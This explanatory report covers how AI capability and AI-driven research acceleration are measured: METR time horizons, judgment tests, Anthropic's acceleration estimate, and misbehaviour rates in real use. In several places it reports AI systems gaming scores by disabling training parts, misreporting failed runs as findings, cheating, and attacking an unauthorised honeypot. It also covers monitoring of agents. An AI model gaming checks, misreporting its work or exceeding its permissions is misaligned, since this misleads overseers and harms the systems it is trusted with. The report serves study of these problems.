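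The choice of tasks can also change the trend. When METR switched to TH1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For models released since 2024, the switch shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, but the tasks have changed again, so the increase from 89 days doesn't show that progress has slowed.

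### The cost of human baselines

Two human baselines for each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialists' time. One METR researcher expects the baselines to cost over a million dollars, or more than $310 an hour, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

At the same hourly rate, 50 tasks of a working month each would take 17,000 hours and cost more than $5 million. If an evaluator needed seven months to build the tasks and time people on them, the models' horizons would roughly quadruple on the current trend, and the new suite could be close to saturation when it was ready.

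Estimating the times is much cheaper but less accurate. In its March analysis, METR calculated that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. Averaging two timed attempts would reduce the factor to about two. If these figures also hold for longer tasks, a task with an estimated length of 32 hours could easily take from 8 to 128 hours, and two timed attempts would narrow the range to 16 to 64 hours.

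Random errors partly cancel out over 50 tasks, so the improvement for the suite as a whole is smaller than this suggests. But averaging over tasks does not remove a bias shared by the people who estimate the times. For example, they might habitually forget how long workers spend on ideas that fail, which would make every task look too short.

A funder could check for this bias by paying for baselines on a random sample of the tasks. Timing two people on ten of the 50 tasks would take 640 hours and cost about $200,000 at the same rate. Given METR's noise figures, this would measure a shared bias to within a factor of about two, which is precise enough to catch an error that made a week's work look like a month's. The few long tasks in TH1.1 with measured times cannot serve as this sample. Some tasks had only an estimate because nobody who tried them succeeded, so the measured ones may well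 be easier.

### Cheaper designs

The MirrorCode benchmark avoids some of the work of inventing long projects. In April 2026, METR announced early results in which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks. In one task, an agent reimplemented a 16,000-line codebase.

Reimplementing an existing program is a convenient long task to test because the design is already done and a grader can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. But having the design also removes most of the decisions about what to build, which are a large part of many long projects. If the original is public, the model may have seen its code during training. And unless someone has timed people on the same job, the claim that it would take them weeks is an estimate.

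*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, gives less formal examples of agents writing a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. These cases show that agents can sometimes do such work, but they don't give a success rate. The writer also thought METR might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026.

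METR has also tried measuring AI agents' work by the money spent on it. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent would achieve more, and above it the person would. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* has the details.

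Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 documented steps, so METR did not have to hire anyone to produce the human results. To estimate what this work would have cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, which someone looking only at the finished code could easily miss.

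The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate. The whole human effort was worth an estimated $250,000.

This design has no pass mark, so a better agent gets further, and saturation is less of a problem than with pass-or-fail tasks. Agents can still cheat. Some switched off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the score but would be useless in practice. The method also requires a project whose progress can be measured as a number, and a good record of what people have achieved on it. So far METR has applied it to one project, and newer models than the ones it tested were already out when The Decoder wrote about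 the results.

MirrorCode more closely matches the adviser's claim about month-long software projects, provided that someone measures how long people take on a sample of its programs. The expenditure horizon is more useful for judging whether an agent or a person would make better use of a research budget.

### What remains unmeasured

A search up to early December 2026 found no public success rate for AI agents on a varied set of month-long tasks with measured human times. The reported results from November cover tasks of up to about a week, and MirrorCode shows that agents can do some longer jobs when the instructions are very precise. The grade for work that takes a month or more is "never made", but this is provisional because a developer may have private results.

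METR's original suite also leaves out work with others. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks involves interacting with other autonomous agents, which would probably make them harder. Over a month, most workers have to ask colleagues questions and deal with changed instructions. A test could give the agent a human manager and record how long the manager spends helping. It would also need to limit that help so that the manager doesn't end up doing the project. The tasks METR does use may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company succeeded at only 35% of its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

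For tasks of almost any length, we lack measurements of whether AI agents are highly reliable. METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in a similar way, but we can't infer from this how long they are now. Many companies couldn't accept an agent that fails one month-long project in five. Measuring a general 99% horizon would require a very large number of tasks, so it is probably more practical to test an agent on several hundred varied examples of one kind of work, such as routine software updates. The result would apply only to that kind of work, but it would be enough for a company that wants to automate it.

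Independent figures for unreleased models are missing for a different reason. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and the November update likewise covers public models. Developers use newer models internally, and including these can change an assessment. Infobae reported that METR, in its study at Anthropic, estimated a larger speed-up in the company's progress than the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given, because METR included unreleased models.

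When an evaluator has already tested an unreleased model, the measurement is graded "made but not published", and the evaluator needs permission to publish the result. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a weaker objection here, because a time horizon and its confidence interval reveal much less about how a company trained a model than the material behind them does. A funder or legislator could start by asking for those two figures for every model in internal use.

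## Work whose success is hard to check

METR's time horizons come mainly from tasks that a program can score, such as making software pass a set of checks. A program can't score much of a researcher's work, such as choosing a question worth asking or making an argument that holds up. People have to judge that work, which takes time, and they sometimes disagree.

### Why tests and training favour the same tasks

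A program can score thousands of attempts overnight for almost nothing, and it applies the same rule every time. An expert might need an hour to score one attempt, and a second expert might disagree. Lee notes that people might not agree on whether a finished task at work was done well. Automatic scoring avoids this problem by narrowing the task. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledged that automatic scoring restricts the form of answers and tends to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments".

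Training favours these tasks for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the developer needs scores that are reliable and easy to produce. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark with a setup that recent training had not focused on, although there was little early data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

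A typical benchmark tests models on the kind of work they have practised most. Suppose a researcher's job is to choose an experiment and then run it, and a model chooses well 40% of the time and runs experiments properly 90% of the time. The model would produce a useful result 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), but it would score 90% on a test that supplied the experiment.

This matters for safety because developers may hand over more than coding. An AI system that took over safety research would have to choose which problems to work on. If it also helped oversee other systems, it would have to design evaluations and judge arguments that a model is safe. Mistakes in this work are easy to miss because a badly designed evaluation can give a reassuring result that looks just like a good one's, whereas broken code usually crashes. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*,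 METR's David Rein uses the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem that people find it harder to evaluate what models do as the models become more capable.

### How experts rate AI judgment

METR included two tests of judgment in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

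Accounts of the first test seem to conflict. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The same article quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is lower than a design METR would use, for example if it only requires a competent attempt. In that case, "borderline useful" would misquote METR by merging the two statements. The definition of the bar is worth checking in the post by Kinniment and colleagues before citing the result, as are the numbers of designs and raters, which the press account omits.

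METR's researchers are well placed to say what METR needs, but a model may not have known what they already had or were planning. Raters who know a design came from a model may also mark it more harshly. The philosophy test has no answer key. If the standard was other people's judgment, a low score could mean poor reasoning or just different taste. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

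Earlier evidence is mixed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to mimic sunlight, found agents significantly weaker where they needed strategic judgment, stealth or a good model of an adversary. The Decoder reports that in METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. This is one person's opinion, but the maintainer decides what the project accepts.

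Epoch AI has tried a broader test on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

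One failure shows why a score of 65% can mislead. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget (the limit on how much text they can produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An experiment like this could meet most of the criteria for layout, code and clarity and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

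In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of the leaders. Again, none met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Epoch's October summary gives no score for employees on the same criteria, and a good employee's first draft might also fall short of 100%. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing such tasks helps Epoch find out what models can't do yet, but if it keeps removing the tasks that models master, every future round will show models failing everything, however much of Epoch's work they have taken over. A record of progress should count the removed tasks as passes.

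### Success rates inside companies

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of its researchers' tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Programs can check code more easily than they can check most research decisions, so difficulty of checking can't be the only reason real work is harder for agents than benchmarks.

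Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from the two companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these figures with the 80% time horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

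Witkin criticizes how METR built its original suite. METR had rated its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", features that make real work harder than a test. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also objects that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional networks, that there were only about three successful human attempts per task, and that paying people by the hour rewarded them for working slowly.

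The point about pay is weaker than it looks, because METR also paid bonuses for speed. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $60 an hour could earn an extra $120 by taking two more hours, but would give up the chance of a $240 bonus for being the fastest. The messiness result is stronger evidence, though it comes from models that are now outdated.

### A gap in level and a gap in trend

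If real work is always harder by the same factor, the trend still holds, and what it predicts only arrives later than forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Part of the gap may also come from how people measure task length. METR thought that a field expert might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people it timed. If OpenAI's task lengths assume its own experts, this could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam accepts that some gap was expected, and he relies more on the slower growth.

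OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula, rearranged, gives the odds of success, p/(1 − p), as (h/t)^β. Using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups of tasks gives:

- March: odds of 0.30 and 0.15, so β ≈ 1.0 and h ≈ 51 minutes
- October: odds of 0.85 and 0.54, so β ≈ 0.66 and h ≈ 2.2 hours

The 50% horizon therefore grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. This growth is slower than METR's latest figure.

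The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which looks like the slow growth that Naam describes. But if the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the March horizon would have been less than 6 minutes, and the 80% horizon would have almost tripled by October. Naam worked from a fuller monthly series, so his estimate may be less sensitive to such small changes. Even so, the evidence that agents do much worse on real research than on benchmarks is considerably stronger than the evidence that they are improving more slowly.

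Company data also have selection effects. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they will probably try harder ones as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Changes in the mix of work can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of everything else. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 44% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

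Benchmarks can distort trends too. Witkin points out that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original suite, have public solutions. Newer models are more likely to have seen those solutions in training, which would make progress look faster than it was. To measure the trend reliably, someone would have to give successive models the same realistic tasks and have people judge the results by the same standard.

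### A blind-scored test of judgment

Parts of such a test exist. METR has used expert raters, and Epoch has repeated its study. In 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had a panel of 40 judges assess AI agents' work on freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them, as Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported. A search up to early December 2026 found no public suite for research judgment that adds blind scoring, published agreement between raters and human work mixed in with the models'. The provisional grade for that combination is "never made". An evaluator could build it like this:

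1. Collect 40 real decisions from research groups, such as which experiment to run next, whether a safety argument is sound, or how to test for a given risk. Include the background documents that a new colleague would get.
2. Have two models, one experienced researcher and one junior researcher work on each.
3. Put all 160 answers into the same format and remove the authors' names.
4. Have three experts from different organisations score each answer separately, using written criteria that include whether they would act on it. Publish how often they agree before they discuss the answers.
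5. Repeat the test every six months with new models, and mix some old answers in with the new ones to see whether the raters' standards have changed.

If each rating takes 45 minutes, a round needs 360 hours of expert time, or $54,000 at $150 an hour. The human answers would cost another $96,000 at eight hours each, but the evaluator could reuse them in later rounds. With 40 tasks, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The test would barely detect a rise as large as OpenAI's, from 23% to 46%, and would miss small improvements.

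Disagreement between raters could ruin this test. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that human experts grading a sample of benchmark answers agreed with each other only 71% of the time. For a yes-or-no verdict, if raters make mistakes independently and equally often, 71% agreement means each is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. If the raters can't distinguish the experienced researchers' answers from the junior ones', the test isn't measuring research skill, so its scores for models mean little.

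The raters might also recognise AI writing, so the evaluator should ask them to guess who wrote each answer. If they guess much better than chance, the scoring isn't blind. Rewriting every answer in a common style would help, but could also repair a weak argument or damage a good one.

Replacing the experts with an AI judge would be cheaper but risky. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and used GPT-6 Astra to judge the papers. Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with the judge's verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems tested, and it came first. TheZvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says its successor seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If developers trained models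 on this test's criteria, the models could similarly produce what human raters score highly instead of what users want, so the evaluator should keep most tasks private and replace some each round.

Experts can also agree and be wrong, especially if they share the same training and the same views about which research is promising. The evaluator could check for this by running a few of the proposed experiments, including some that the raters disliked, and comparing the results with the scores.

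## How much AI speeds up AI development

AI agents that are bad at choosing experiments can still speed up AI development by helping the people who choose the experiments. How much they do so matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each new model and prepare for the next. Companies mostly publish figures on how much work AI does, which are a poor guide to how much faster AI makes their models improve.

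### Code, time and progress

People often confuse three quantities:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes;
- researcher uplift, which is how much more a researcher gets done in the same time with AI than without it;
- the rate of progress, which is how quickly the company's models improve, usually compared with an earlier period.

Suppose a team needs ten weeks to improve a model. Its own work takes two weeks, half of that coding, and it spends the other eight waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. Then AI starts writing 90% of the code, and coding becomes eight times as fast:

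- Coding takes an eighth of a week instead of a week.
- The team's own work takes 1.125 weeks instead of two, so researcher uplift is 2/1.125, or about 1.8.
- The whole improvement takes 9.125 weeks instead of ten, so progress is 10/9.125, or about 1.1, times as fast.

On a hypothetical team, AI writes nearly all the code and the researchers are almost twice as productive, but the models improve only 10% faster. The effect could be larger on a real team, which would use some of the waiting time for other projects and might also use AI to choose better experiments. The share of code that AI writes is not enough to work out how much it speeds up development.

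Anthropic's leadership estimates that AI writes more than 90% of the company's code, including scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder. In the second quarter of 2026, its developers produced eight times as much code as before they had coding agents. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what the eightfold rise implies about researcher uplift from coding agents. In the example above, the team would write only about 1.8 times as much code per week of its own work, because each piece of code still requires the same amount of other work. If output rises eightfold, developers must be writing much more code for each hour of other work, presumably because they find the extra code worth having. Researcher uplift is above two in all of Kwa's models, under standard economic assumptions and if a line of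 code is as good as it used to be.

The assumption about quality is doubtful. One commenter on Kwa's note says they now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Only Claude, Anthropic's model, had checked the mathematics.

### Surveys and a trial that stopped working

It is easier to ask researchers how much AI helps them, but their answers are hard to interpret. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that the model Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the real figure was a bit lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked which question the employees were given and how long they spent answering, and requested that Anthropic's leaders give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity.

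METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two can differ because people also use AI for work that otherwise wouldn't have been worth their time. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they were thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

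Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

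METR no longer trusts the design, as it explains in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Some developers declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer withholds those five, the trial shows no saving.

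Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that ways of working have also changed. A developer who supervises several agents at once spends the same hour on several tasks, so time per task no longer has a clear meaning. Bowley doubts that anyone can run a practical controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI. One option would be to compare a new model with last year's, since developers might be less likely to refuse to use an older model than to refuse to work without AI. This would measure the gain from one model to the next. The experiment should count finished work over a week or more instead of timing single tasks.

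### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the extent to which AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. The paper rates most of them for feasibility and sensitivity but gives no cost estimates. The table summarises the proposed metrics and adds who would have the data.

| Metric | What it would show | Who has the data | Cost of reporting |
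|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Developers and outside evaluators | Low, but companies may omit weak results |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Whoever runs the experiment | Moderate; skilled participants are expensive |
| Staged sabotage by AI | How much of it the company's oversight catches | Developer | High; needs a realistic copy of the research set-up |
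| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight the models need | Developers and outside evaluators | Low; many already run such tests |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | How quickly AI research makes models more efficient | Developer; outsiders can estimate some of it | Low to moderate; may require training extra models |
| Staff surveys | Reported use and time saved, by team | Developer | Low |
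| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far decisions rely on AI, and who checks it | Developer | Moderate to high effort; very sensitive |
| Researchers' use of time | Any shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Developer | Moderate; needs tracking software and raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in AI-made work | How many errors get past review | Developer | High effort; sensitive |
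| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight is needed | Developer | High effort; could damage trust in products |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the work | Developer; headcounts are partly public | Low effort, but pay data are sensitive |
| Computing power by activity | Any shift towards running AI inside the company | Developer; outsiders can make rough estimates | Fairly low effort; suits confidential reporting |
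| Computing power's share of research spending | Whether capital is replacing labour | Developer | Fairly low effort; suits confidential reporting |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much autonomy the company allows | Developer | Fairly low effort; needs regular updates |

Most of these metrics track how much of AI development is automated or how well people can oversee that automation. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score tracks the rate of progress most directly, but it can't show whether AI, better data or a human insight caused the improvement. Headcount can also mislead. Researchers may become more valuable while AI still needs their direction, so a company could hire more of them even as AI does more of the research.

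Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They also suggest that companies compare safety teams with capabilities teams, since AI might speed up the two kinds of research by different amounts. Governments could collect the sensitive metrics confidentially and publish only industry totals.

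### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The METR study that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 used several of these metrics. METR's account, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists benchmark scores for internal models, records of training efficiency, headcounts, surveys by team, lines of code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the study, so METR depended partly on the company's own experts. Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive.

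The main published result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so the systems don't all have to take the same tests. To look for acceleration, the analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

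METR estimated that ratio at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with October 2025 as the dividing date. A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The lower figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three of the unreleased models in METR's data, whose training ended between July and October.

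METR's overall estimate is that in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range reflects METR's judgment after seeing all the evidence, while the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical uncertainty in the index. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) gives the wider range as 1.5 to 2.5, so the current version of METR's report is worth checking before citing the range.

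Staff reported far larger gains in informal Slack polls. Those who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

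### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this number very uncertain. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. For example, if progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 units a year.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that the computing power used to train models had not begun to grow faster. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to the current acceleration.

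The timing also fits, since the index began to climb faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas, and one said people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". They said AI helped mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, although there were early signs of autonomous research.

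This is reasonable evidence that AI contributed, but weak support for a figure as specific as 80%. Ruling out other causes works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and many things besides Claude's coding ability could have changed at Anthropic around October 2025. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the number. It could get better evidence by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others and comparing their results. This would slow the company down somewhat, and it would measure the gain for a team rather than for the whole company.

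### Objections to the twofold estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. When he adjusts the index analysis for this jump, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer his argument, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps from one model to the next.

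Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. It also repeated the index analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a ratio of around two. But these checks can't show whether the jump from Mythos will last. The simplest test is to wait for more models, since the slope should fall back if Ord is right.

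The index could also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR accepts this and limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. Agents succeed at OpenAI's own research tasks much less often than benchmarks would suggest, which gives the objection some support. But METR says the index has sometimes understated real-world effects too. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not risen much faster even as AI has helped solve famous open problems.

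METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. In the example with 10 and 19 points a year, if a normal earlier pace were 14 points, the ratio would fall to about 1.4, even though the models would still be improving by 19 points a year today. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, which METR thinks could mean that Anthropic was catching up or had tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

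METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates may have risen further recently, and automating more research would add to the pace. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms for the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. According to METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the team disagreed, although most who worked on the project came to accept the twofold estimate.

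The hardest objection to answer is that the redactions make the estimate difficult to check. Sam McCandlish's reason for them is that the details could help others go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR could not publish more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A second evaluator could read the full report of about 100 pages under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether it agrees.

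### A threshold at twofold

The exact number matters because Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In a separate review, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

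No available method can distinguish a figure of 1.97, which is below the threshold of two, from 2.1, which is above it. Legislators who write such a threshold into law should therefore specify how to treat uncertainty. For example, METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would already trigger a rule based on the upper end of the interval, but not a rule based on the lower end.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based this on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. In his statement of 5 November, which ETV Bharat carries, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its speed and of where it stands against its safety policy. A search up to early December 2026 found no such report.

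### No comparable figure for other companies

The same search found no comparable outside measurement of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, so the provisional grade for those companies is "never made". For Anthropic, the redacted evidence is graded "made but not published", and METR's published estimate will soon be out of date if the pace is still changing.

OpenAI has started to publish some of the missing data. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, it published in late November how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same so that everyone could use the figures to judge the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The test needs no human judges and doesn't saturate as quickly as a set of questions. Companies would have to use the same private text and count its units the same way for their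 figures to be comparable.

Perplexity also misses much of what has recently made models better. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) points out that it does not capture improvements made after pretraining, such as training models to reason. METR preferred "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better methods. If a new model is trained with twice the computing power, using methods that need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. It is hard to decide when two very different models have "the same performance", since no single benchmark works for both.

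There is still no agreed definition of the rate of progress and no regular series of figures that outsiders have checked. A funder could ask several companies to let one evaluator publish the same short set of numbers every six months:

- the yearly rise in a shared capability index, including unreleased models, and the ratio to a fixed baseline period;
- the growth in training compute over the same periods;
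- the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score.

The index should include some tasks that people grade, and the evaluator should choose the benchmarks. Publishing the yearly rise as well as the ratio matters because a company that improved slowly in the past can have a high ratio while now improving no faster than its rivals. Competitors could use these numbers to tell how fast a company is improving, so some companies may agree only to publication of an industry average.

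## How often models misbehave in real use

The agents that speed up AI development work inside companies' own systems, where they can delete data, use passwords or switch off safeguards. Other agents do similar work for customers. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise these agents needs to know how often they do something seriously wrong, but there is little public evidence about that.

### Why a test result is not a rate

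A test can show that a model will misbehave in some situation. The rate of misbehavior in real use is the number of incidents divided by the number of runs or hours in which one could have happened. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task.

Propensity tests usually put the model in situations that tempt it to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents try to solve extremely hard hacking problems. An easier target, called a honeypot, sits in a part of the test's infrastructure that they have no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Hardly any customer's work looks like this, so we can infer very little from the 55.4% about how often Sol attacks systems without permission in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that Astra's result does not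 show that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat in 25 scenarios. The rates ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. These figures help compare models, but a different set of scenarios would give different percentages.

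Incident reports describe real events, but they rarely include how much the systems were used. If reported incidents double in a year while use of agents quadruples, the number of reported incidents per use has halved, but someone who sees only the reports will think misbehavior is becoming more common.

Some developers know how many runs they have checked, so they can calculate how often their models misbehave. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system has reviewed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, and that each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected less than 1% of traffic. But 1% of ten million runs is 100,000, so "less than 1%" could mean a negligible problem or a large one.

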